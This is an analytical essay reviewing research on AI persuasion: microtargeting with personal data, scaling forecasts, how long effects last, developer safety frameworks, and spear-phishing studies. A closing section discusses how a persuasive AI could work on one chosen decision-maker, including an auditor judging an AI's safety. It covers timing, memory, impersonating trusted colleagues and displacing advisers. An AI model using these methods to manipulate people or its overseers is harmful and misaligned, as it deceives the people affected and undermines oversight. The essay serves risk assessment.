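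More facts did help in a study of shoppers. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) estimated the effect of sending each shopper the message most likely to make them choose an efficient light bulb. Compared with the best uniform message, targeting on the ten most useful facts about each person lowered average energy intensity by 0.01, and targeting on the best twenty lowered it by 0.04. A change of 0.01 can mean more than half a percent less energy used. As with the weekend in Rome, there may be more to tailor in a message about a purchase than in one about a policy.

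### Do groups respond alike?

Much of political science suggests that persuasive messages have similar effects on different groups. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an experiment repeated in 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each time, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched current campaign ads or a car insurance ad and then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Across 59 comparisons with 34,000 people, the ads moved ratings an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Effects were similar in battleground states and elsewhere, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

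Ads moved Democrats 0.9 points more than Republicans on the 0 to 100 scale, with an interval from roughly −0.8 to 2.6. That interval includes no difference, but also differences larger than the average effect, so "similar" covers a fairly wide range. Even with 34,000 people, a study of effects this small can only rule out large differences.

The experiments also show how easily small studies produce differences that don't exist. The 59 results for candidate ratings varied no more than we would expect by chance, yet four were statistically significant. One of those ads had a large positive effect and three seemed to backfire. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those four results, theorists would have started looking for explanations in the ads, the dates or the audiences.

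Coppock (2022) extends the argument to policy attitudes in *Persuasion in Parallel*. He claims that people on both sides update their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, about 1,000 Americans and a separate group of policy professionals read either an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax or nothing. Democrats and Republicans started far apart on a 7-point scale, and both moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a point.

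In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock separates two versions of the claim. The strong version, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to refute, and his own experiments contain counterexamples. The weak version is that a message doesn't move one group towards its position and another away from it, and he found no exceptions in any of his experiments.

Neither version shows how much targeting can add, because that depends on whether groups rank messages differently. The most relevant evidence in the book is Coppock's finding that messages with a large effect on Democrats tended to have a large effect on Republicans. He found the same for liberals and conservatives, Black and white Americans, and men and women. This is close to case A above, where one message is best for everyone.

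Still, the correlation doesn't have to be perfect, and even small departures from it can help a campaign. Coppock gives the example of a message that moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a difference he considers rarely important in politics. If a second message moved Democrats by 5 and Republicans by 3, either message alone would average 4 points with an equal number of voters from each party. Targeting by party would average 5, a 25 percent gain. So people can respond mostly in parallel, as Coppock argues, and targeting by party can still help, as Tappin's team found.

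All these studies compare the averages of large groups, so their results put an upper limit on what a campaign can gain from knowing someone's party, race or sex. They provide little evidence about how differently two people in the same group respond, which a model with detailed information might exploit. An indirect sign of such differences would be a wider spread of ratings among people who received a message than in the control group. If ratings in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points, individual effects with a standard deviation of 5 would raise it to 20.6, which a study could detect with about 8,500 people per group. Effects with a standard deviation of 2 would raise it only to 20.1, and a study would need about 300,000 people per group to detect that. These figures assume that ratings follow a bell curve and that effects are unrelated to a person's starting opinion,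 both doubtful on a scale with fixed ends.

### Predicting what convinces one person

The other half of the calculation is prediction, which researchers have tested more directly, with modest early results. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used old debates from a website where readers voted on which side they agreed with before and after reading. Given a description of a reader and the text of a debate on abortion, gay marriage or the death penalty, GPT-4 correctly predicted the reader's final position (for, against or undecided) 44 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for crowdworkers and 33 percent for random guessing.

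GPT-4 did almost as well, at 43 percent, when predicting the reader's position before the debate. Its accuracy therefore came mostly from predicting who holds which opinion, but a campaign needs to predict whose opinion will change. A conventional classifier trained on other voters' answers reached 58 percent on the same task, so readers' traits contained more information than the language models extracted.

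Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, came closer to the real problem. They tried to predict which comments on r/changemyview, the forum from the Zurich experiment, a particular user would credit with changing their mind. For each post, they had an average of 784 earlier Reddit posts and comments by the same user. They trained one small model to find relevant passages in this history and another to turn those passages into a short profile. Both models learned from whether the profiles led to correct predictions.

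The researchers scored the predictions with F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of successful comments that the model identified with the share of its predicted successes that were correct. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model making the prediction | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
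|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The study's summary highlights the rise in F1 from 33 to 47 percent, but AUC rose much less. A model can improve its F1 by predicting success more often, without getting better at telling persuasive comments from unpersuasive ones. If successes and failures were equally common, the AUC figures for Llama 3.3 70B would correspond to correlations of about 0.27 without the user's history and 0.32 with it. Both are near the 0.3 in the worked example. But most of that accuracy came from the post and the comment, and hundreds of pages of the user's writing added only a little.

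Finding the useful parts of the history was also hard. On a scale where 1 is a perfect choice of five past records, the trained search scored 0.62 and a random choice scored 0.61. Simpler ways of summarizing a user's whole history often made predictions worse than using no history, and GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.25 to about 0.1 with each of them. Anyone using a large file of personal data to persuade people would have to solve this problem first.

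### What a more capable model could improve

A more capable model could predict people's responses better or write a wider range of messages to choose from. Like the earlier example, the table is an illustration. It shows the gain from targeting for different numbers of messages, assuming that all messages have the same average effect and that person-specific effects are 2 points.

| Correlation between predictions and truth | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
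|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Using a hundred times as many messages roughly doubles the gain, while raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles it exactly. Any current model can write a thousand messages in minutes, but the table assumes that the messages are independent, and a thousand arguments for the same tax are mostly variations on a few. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored messages made nearly the same main arguments as its generic ones. A better model would help more if it found different arguments, such as one that strongly persuades farmers and nobody else. Such arguments would also increase the person-specific effects, which depend on the messages as well as on the people.

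The evidence on whether larger models predict people better is mixed. In Park's study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama ranked comments better than the 8-billion one, both with and without a profile, though Meta also trained the larger model later and differently. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, found no such advantage. The researchers gave 19 models 12 weeks of app records for each of 150 synthetic users, covering clothes, food, housing and travel, and asked 300 everyday questions that a good assistant would answer using those records. Another model graded how well each answer used the records, from 1 to 5.

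Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 1.81, the 8-billion model 2.56, the 14-billion model 2.60 and the 32-billion model 2.42. Size helped a lot up to 8 billion parameters but made little difference above that. The best of the 19 models, Gemini Flash, scored 3.90. Models did better when given only the relevant records, so part of the difficulty was again finding the useful information.

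This benchmark measures helpful service, and a model that recommends the right restaurant may still fail to pick the argument that would change someone's mind. The users are also synthetic, although the researchers modelled them on real, anonymized records. Still, the results suggest that models won't automatically get better at using personal data as they grow. A developer could train for this directly, however, and the reward model in the *Levers* experiments shows that training on measured changes in opinion can work for messages in general.

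### How many people a test needs

Small gains are also hard to measure, which limits what a null result can tell us. Suppose that after adjusting for people's first ratings, their final ratings still vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points at the usual significance threshold, a study needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 0.43)² ≈ 34,000

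The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Halving the gain to be detected or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of people needed.

Very few studies of personal data are close to that size. Judging by its reported p-value, the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts could reliably detect a difference of about three points or more, partly because only about 1,400 people read a generic message. The limit for Argyle's team was about 1.5 points. These experiments are good evidence that tailoring doesn't produce a large gain, but they provide almost no evidence against a gain of half a point.

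Small studies can also exaggerate a gain, as may have happened with the Rome ad. If the true gain were 0.43 points, a study with 150 people per group would find a significant result about 5 percent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no gain. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 4.5 points in size, about ten times the true gain, and about three in ten of those estimates would show a loss instead of a gain. Detecting a difference in how much personal data helps two halves of the sample, such as older and younger people, takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

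## Can the measured trends be extended to far more capable systems?

A forecast needs a slope and an amount of growth. The *Levers* experiments supply three slopes: 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute across all models, 1.83 among the chat-tuned models and 0.32 among the developer post-trained ones. The forecast is then:

gain = slope × log₁₀(growth in compute)

The slope for all models is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 points (3 × 1.59). Adding ten points would take about 6.3 tenfold increases (10 ÷ 1.59), or about two million times the compute.

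Putting dates on an extended trend requires a growth rate for training compute. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

| Slope | Gain from 1,000 times the compute | Compute needed for 10 more points | Gain per year at fivefold growth | Years to gain 10 points |
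|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1.59 | 4.8 points | 2 million times | 1.1 points | 9 |
| Chat-tuned, 1.83 | 5.5 points | 290,000 times | 1.3 points | 8 |
| Developer post-trained, 0.32 | 1.0 point | 10³¹ times | 0.2 points | 45 |

The projections depend heavily on which slope is used and on the error in that slope. Across the interval for all models (1.07 to 2.13), a thousandfold increase in compute adds between 3.2 and 6.4 points, and gaining ten points takes between 50,000 and 2 billion times the compute. The interval for the developer post-trained models includes zero, so their row is compatible with no gain.

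The nine years in the first row also depend on growth that nobody could pay for. Epoch AI uses $200 million as a rough cost for pre-training GPT-4.5. Two million times that is $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the cost after nine years would still be about $18 trillion. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to add ten points on this trend. In their list of limits on future persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that it is unclear how long investment in computing can sustain larger models.

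### Compute and capability have come apart

The forecast uses pre-training compute as a proxy for how advanced a model is, which was reasonable while each generation was much bigger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. The trend line for all models predicts a gain of 3.2 points from each hundredfold increase. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many tasks, including coding and search.

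Developers found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until recently, most spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches one that cost $200 million to pre-train.

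The cheaper model is one tenfold step below the expensive one on the persuasion graph, so the trend line predicts that it will be 1.6 points less persuasive, even though the two are equally capable in general. If persuasiveness depends on general capability, forecasts based on compute are too low, because capability now rises faster than compute. If it depends on size, the forecast of 1.1 points a year is too high for the models people actually use. Epoch AI notes that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That increase is under half a tenfold step, so the trend predicts a gain of less than 0.8 points over the whole period.

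The results for newer models lean towards size as the driver of persuasiveness, or at least away from general capability. GPT-5.4 was no more persuasive than ChatGPT-4o, and Grok 4 was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4 despite its high score on a very hard exam. This may be because reasoning training mostly rewards answers that software can check, such as a proof or a working program, and software can't check whether an answer changed someone's mind. A developer could reward persuasion too, as *Levers* did on a small scale with its reward model.

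Epoch AI expected the break in the compute trend to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, so it would soon match pre-training compute, and further progress would then require larger totals again. Epoch AI also notes that "training compute" is getting harder to define. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The same ambiguity affects any graph of persuasiveness against compute.

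### Where the line might bend

The largest tested models used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training, and the tested range covers just under five orders of magnitude. Extending the trend to models with two million times more compute would add more than six, so the extrapolation would be longer than the range used to estimate the slope. The data for chat-tuned models stop at a lower level of compute, so applying their trend to the largest models of 2025 is already extrapolation.

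On a scale that ends at 100, a straight line has to bend somewhere. To see how much this matters, suppose that the best model now moves people by 12 points and that the next tenfold step adds 1.59. Suppose also that each step closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling C. After n steps:

gain = (C − 12) × [1 − (1 − 1.59 ÷ (C − 12))ⁿ]

| Ceiling | Gain from 1,000 times the compute | Gain from 2 million times the compute |
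|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 30 points | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 50 points | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| None | 4.8 | 10.0 |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the four curves differ by less than one point. Results vary more than that between studies, so no experiment on models of the next few years is likely to reveal whether the ceiling is at 20 points or 50. The small gap between the curves also means that a ceiling barely affects the medium-term forecast unless it is very close to current levels. For conversations, the ceiling can't be much below 16 points, because the best combination of methods in *Levers* reached 15.9.

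### How much information can a reader take in?

The best-supported explanation for why AI is more persuasive than people in text is that it gives more information, but how much a reader can take in limits this advantage. In the expert study, the AI lost 4.2 points when limits on speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If the relation is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of claims, such as from 37 to 74, would add about 2.6 points.

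People would have to read any extra claims a more capable model made. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes eight minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so twice as much text, which would take 16 minutes to read, would leave no time to answer. The AI used about 50 words per claim, and a model could use fewer, but it would then have less room to explain why its claims matter. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out which ones are important. In *Levers*, the extra claims from the information instruction added fewer points than expected, which is already a sign of diminishing returns.

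How soon the gains run out depends on why more claims persuade more, which the data don't settle. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities:

- Each claim adds a little. The gains would then end when people run out of time or patience to read.
- A longer list is more likely to include the argument that this particular reader finds convincing. A model good enough to guess that argument could drop the rest, so reading time would no longer hold it back.
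- People treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Once the case looks strong, extra claims would add nothing, however good the model.

The second possibility leaves by far the most room for a more capable system to improve, but it depends on predicting what will convince a particular person, which current models do poorly.

### Methods and subjects outside the data

A curve fitted to today's methods can't show the effect of a method nobody has tried. In the single-message study, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for static messages from models not trained to persuade. A year later, GPT-4.5 reached 14.7 points in conversations where it had to give plenty of facts. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different countries and issues. The 12-point estimate may well be right for static messages,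 but it gave little indication of how persuasive conversations would be.

Predictions based on a mechanism may be more useful than extending a measured trend. In the July 2025 preprint of *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. The expert study, which began three months later, found that AI did surpass them. The slope for compute could not have predicted this result because it includes no comparison with people.

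Nearly all the points on the curves also come from political opinions. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people into bad choices, for example in a simulated investment or when picking a dietary supplement. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A slope measured on opinions about the state pension may therefore be a poor guide to how well future models will sell a fraudulent investment. Google DeepMind next plans to study audio, images and video, and models that can act as well as talk.

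### Will AI become superhuman at persuasion?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasive AI could do lasting damage even if no AI seeks power for itself. It could strengthen whoever has the money to use it, and it could make society as a whole worse at reasoning about important decisions. In a survey that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI researchers rated large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most concerning and plausible risks.

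Part of the disagreement is about whether "superhuman" means more persuasive than the best available people in a text conversation, or able to talk almost anybody into almost anything. The expert study suggests that AI already meets the first definition, but it is far from meeting the second. Just over half of the people who began opposed to a stance still didn't support it after talking to the AI. AI's lead over human persuaders so far also comes more from speed than from any deeper insight into people.

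The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. He reasons that if listeners had been easy to exploit, listening would have harmed them and they would have stopped, so people evolved ways to check what they hear. They compare it with what they already believe, look for good reasons and keep track of who has been reliable. Mercier argues that propaganda and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds and work best when they tell people what they are already inclined to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

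The persuasion experiments support this view less than one might expect. Mercier's account allows good arguments to change minds, and a model can supply good arguments, or ones that look good, on any topic. People's checking of claims also seems to have failed in the expert study. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

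A defender of Mercier could answer that the participants had little reason to check anything. They were paid, nothing depended on their answer, and they heard only one side. In ordinary life people can look a claim up, ask a friend or listen to the opposing campaign, and an opinion that isn't reinforced should drift back to what it was.

A follow-up survey in September 2026 partly bears this out. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same stances. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. If the extra persuasion from larger models faded at the same rate, the 4.8 points gained from a thousandfold increase in compute would shrink to about 0.7. The AI also had no detectable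 effect on the share people donated from a new bonus they received after about four and a half months.

The same survey is also evidence against the idea that AI persuasion is shallow. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did (14 percent compared with 5). Politeness towards the researchers also does not easily explain an effect that is still measurable months later.

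### Attention as the limit

The other main argument for limited returns has nothing to do with how persuadable people are. A campaign's total effect depends on how many people engage with it as well as on how far each one moves:

average effect on the public = share who have the conversation × effect on those who do

Suppose that 1 percent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and move by 14 points, so the average voter moves by 0.14 points. A thousandfold increase in compute would raise the 14 to 18.8 and the average to 0.19. Today's model would achieve the same average if 1.34 percent of voters talked to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, across digital content, the number of people who see something varies far more than how persuasive it is to those who see it. They add that a persuasive AI still has to reach people through platforms that can verify accounts and block it. People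 might also learn to dismiss arguments from a machine, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

This limit applies much less to the companies that run general-purpose assistants, because they don't have to recruit anyone. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and these conversations can shift their views even when nobody has told the model to persuade. The companies also decide which positions their models will argue for, which Hackenburg and colleagues see as a possible source of power even if every campaign has access to the same models. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion from drifting back or shift it further, but researchers have yet to test this. If repetition has either effect, the frequency of contact would matter more than the next few tenfold increases in compute.

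### How developers treat the risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for detecting and containing dangerous abilities in its models, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. The others were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy. Each risk had a scale from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It has also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions.

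OpenAI didn't say which of the five tests persuasion fails. "Measurable" seems unlikely, although measuring persuasion takes thousands of people instead of an automated test. "Instantaneous or impossible to undo" is a more likely candidate, since most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. But an election result or the loss of someone's savings doesn't fade. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts that OpenAI's own concerns about persuasion are ordinary and reversible, but doubts that the threat will stay that way. Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions. One critic called the change a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought that terms of service could deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as chemical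 weapons.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", meaning that a model that reaches it could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. This definition doesn't specify a number of points, so the measured trends can't show how far away the threshold is. King calls the level exploratory and says that the company based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation studies.

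Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold and adds lower "tracked" levels that give earlier notice of some risks, but not of manipulation. One of its procedures could miss the kind of gain that has mattered most so far. To decide whether an updated model needs a full reassessment, the company looks at features such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may add some lighter tests. The spring 2025 version of GPT-4o was three points more persuasive than its predecessor, probably with the same amount of pre-training. A similar update would trigger a full reassessment only if its general scores also jumped or the lighter tests happened to measure persuasion.

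OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better safeguard than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch an organized campaign that uses OpenAI's own service, but not one that runs an open model on its own computers, and the *Levers* experiments showed that a small open model can be as persuasive as GPT-4o with the right help.

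OpenAI's rules may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks, a risk OpenAI had continued to track.

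## What if the target is one chosen person?

The greatest worry about persuasive AI is that a capable system could work for weeks on one person, such as a minister about to sign a contract, an executive weighing a merger, or an auditor deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. Nobody has tested this in an experiment. Researchers have mostly measured average changes of opinion among paid strangers who talked to a model once, for about ten minutes, on a subject the researchers chose. The table lists the main differences between the two cases and whether each would probably make the effect on a single target larger or smaller.

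| | Typical experiment | One chosen decision-maker | Probable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | One conversation | Many, over weeks | Up, by an unknown amount |
| Timing | Set by the researchers | Set by the persuader | Up |
| Personal data | A few traits and one opinion | Private records, memory of past talks | Up, but little so far |
| Relationship | Strangers | Trust built up over time | Up, though advisers already have it |
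| Number of targets | Thousands | One, with no substitute | Down |
| Knowledge | General public | Expert with a settled view | Down |
| Other voices | None | Advisers and rivals | Down |
| Outcome | A rating | A decision with consequences | Unclear |

### How fast the effect of one conversation fades

A month after the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 percent of the effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o remained, and 42 percent of the effect of the second. In the expert study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, though the AI still led the human persuaders by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but people in the AI and human groups returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for who returned.

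*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, reports that changes in moral judgments were still present after 14 to 16 days, but only 47 people, with an average age under 23, completed that follow-up.

These results suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect kept only 39 percent of its size each month, the AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to a thousandth of a point after ten months. The two large follow-ups combined imply that the effect shrinks by about 61 percent in the first month and then by about 10 percent of the remainder each month. This estimate is rough because the studies used different models and issues, and the 1.9-point figure is imprecise.

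The fading of persuasive effects does little to protect someone whose calendar the persuader knows. A political campaign needs opinions to last until election day, but a persuader who knows that a committee meets on Thursday can talk to its chair on Wednesday, so that the effect is still near its full strength at the meeting. If the chair signs a contract that morning, it stays signed even after her opinion drifts back.

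### Does repeated contact add up?

A second conversation might add to what remains of the first one's effect, or it might only restore what has faded. Suppose a persuader holds six conversations with the same person, a month apart, each of which would move a new listener by 13 points, and the effect fades at the rates above. The table shows the result under each assumption.

| | Just after the sixth conversation | One month later |
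|---|---|---|
| Each conversation adds its full effect | 34 points | 24 points |
| Each conversation only restores what has faded | 13 points | 5 points |

The answer is probably in between, since a persuader is likely to use its best arguments early and someone who has already moved 30 points has less room to move further. But we can't narrow the range with existing studies, because both assumptions predict the same result for a single conversation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one conversation or to several on the same issue.

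Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, went part of the way. They had Italian adults talk to the same model about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, once a week for four weeks. The result is a public dataset of 3,080 conversations, which can't settle the question for three reasons:

- Everyone in the dataset had all four conversations, so there is no group that had only one.
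- The models had no fixed position to argue for. A hidden instruction told them to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, and participants judged for themselves how far each conversation had changed their view.
- Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four weeks. Those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed arguing with a chatbot.

Repeated contact could also work by building trust. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. The 992 participants each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with other people. Their sense of closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 over the study, on a scale where the average was about 4.2. They also came to see the model as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

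After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or a subject-matter expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people. If officials reacted the same way, a persuader could gain influence partly by displacing the advisers who might contradict it. The study is only weak evidence for this, because the participants had volunteered to discuss their private lives with an AI and the model was not promoting a position. There was also no comparison group that went without AI, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions every day.

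### What memory and private records add

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three versions of the model. One kept no information between sessions. Another received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The third received a profile that another model had written from the participant's answers to a survey of about 26 minutes on personality, life events, hobbies and personal circumstances. People noticed the personalization, but neither personalized version made them feel closer to the model than the first version did.

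Personalization even seems to have made people warier at first. After the first session, participants in both personalized groups were less ready to take the model's advice. Their readiness then rose, and according to the fitted trend, the survey group had closed about half of the gap by day five. The model with memory had no stored information about participants on the first day, so its instructions to personalize, rather than any personal data, may have put people off. A persuader that shows how much it knows could also alarm a guarded official.

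Memory may help a persuader in two ways. The rate at which people revealed personal facts rose faster with the model that remembered them. In a final task, people also accepted more of that model's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results are exploratory and uncorrected for the number of tests. If the first result is real, a persuader with memory would also collect better data over time.

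In the *Levers* experiments, personal data from a short survey added 0.43 points. Private records could contain things that surveys don't cover, such as a debt, a grudge or a promise to a colleague. No persuasion experiment has given a model records like these, so the small gain from survey data is weak evidence about what a full file on one person would add.

### Emails written for one recipient

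Research on spear phishing comes closer to using such a file. Spear phishing means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular recipient, usually to get them to click a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one email to each of 101 people, mostly students and others connected to universities. The recipients were divided into four groups. For each person in two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web and wrote a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

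| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI email based on the recipient's profile | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

The experts wrote a single email offering a research collaboration, which suited anyone at a university. The AI used an individual profile of each recipient and did equally well, so the experiment gives no sign that the profiles helped. They may still have helped, because the two sets of emails also had different writers, and each group had only about 25 people, which makes a rate of 54 percent uncertain by about 20 points either way. The recipients had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they were expecting messages from strangers.

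Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, better isolated the effect of personal detail. They asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own workplaces. The least personal emails mentioned only the employer. The second level added the worker's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. Each added level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 0 to 100 scale and raised the odds that workers said they would click by 28 percent. From the least to the most personal emails, that is a gain of about 7 points and a rough doubling of the odds.

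The workers knew that the emails were fake and only reported what they would do. They had also supplied the details themselves, whereas an attacker would have to find or guess them. Even so, details that were vague, wrong or out of place made some emails look more suspicious. For example, one worker's real project might never come up in an email from outside the company. Wrong tailoring also harmed political messages.

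A phishing email only has to convince the recipient that the sender is genuine for long enough to get a click. It doesn't have to change their mind about a policy, so these results are poor evidence of how much personal data helps an argument. They do suggest a method that the political experiments leave out. In a comparison they added afterwards, Francia and colleagues found that emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker were more convincing than emails from a department. A persuader that knew whom an official trusted could impersonate that person instead of having to earn the official's trust itself.

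### Tests on simulated people

Some researchers have instead studied detailed profiles and long campaigns on simulated participants. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten models try to persuade simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client according to a written profile and also scored the result. When the persuader could read the profile too, its average persuasion score rose by 18 percent. In the *Levers* experiments, personal data increased the effect on real people by only about 5 percent.

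The simulation's design favours personal data, because the profile that the persuader reads is also the client model's instructions. Real people have no such instructions, and a file about them is at best an incomplete guide to how they will react. Han and colleagues checked the simulation against people. They had simulated clients rewrite the last reply in real Reddit debates, and the scores for the rewritten debates separated the successful debates from the unsuccessful ones with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. In another check, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and the scores correlated at about 0.45 with those from simulated versions of the same people. These results show that the simulation captures something about how people respond, but not that it measures the value of personal data accurately.

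*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much longer campaign, covering more than ten years of car insurance renewals with 60 invented customers whose circumstances changed after events such as an accident or a loss of income. The system stores what each customer said, which approaches worked on that customer and why. It did better than other memory systems on every measure, scoring 4.10 or 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, depending on the underlying model.

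A patient persuader would want a system that records what works on one person. But models wrote most of the customers' lines, human annotators wrote some, and another model scored the exchanges from which the system learned which strategies to prefer. A real official doesn't score each reply, so a persuader would have to guess from the official's tone whether a strategy had worked. With eight strategies and a dozen conversations, the persuader could try each one only once or twice.

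### Opinions and decisions

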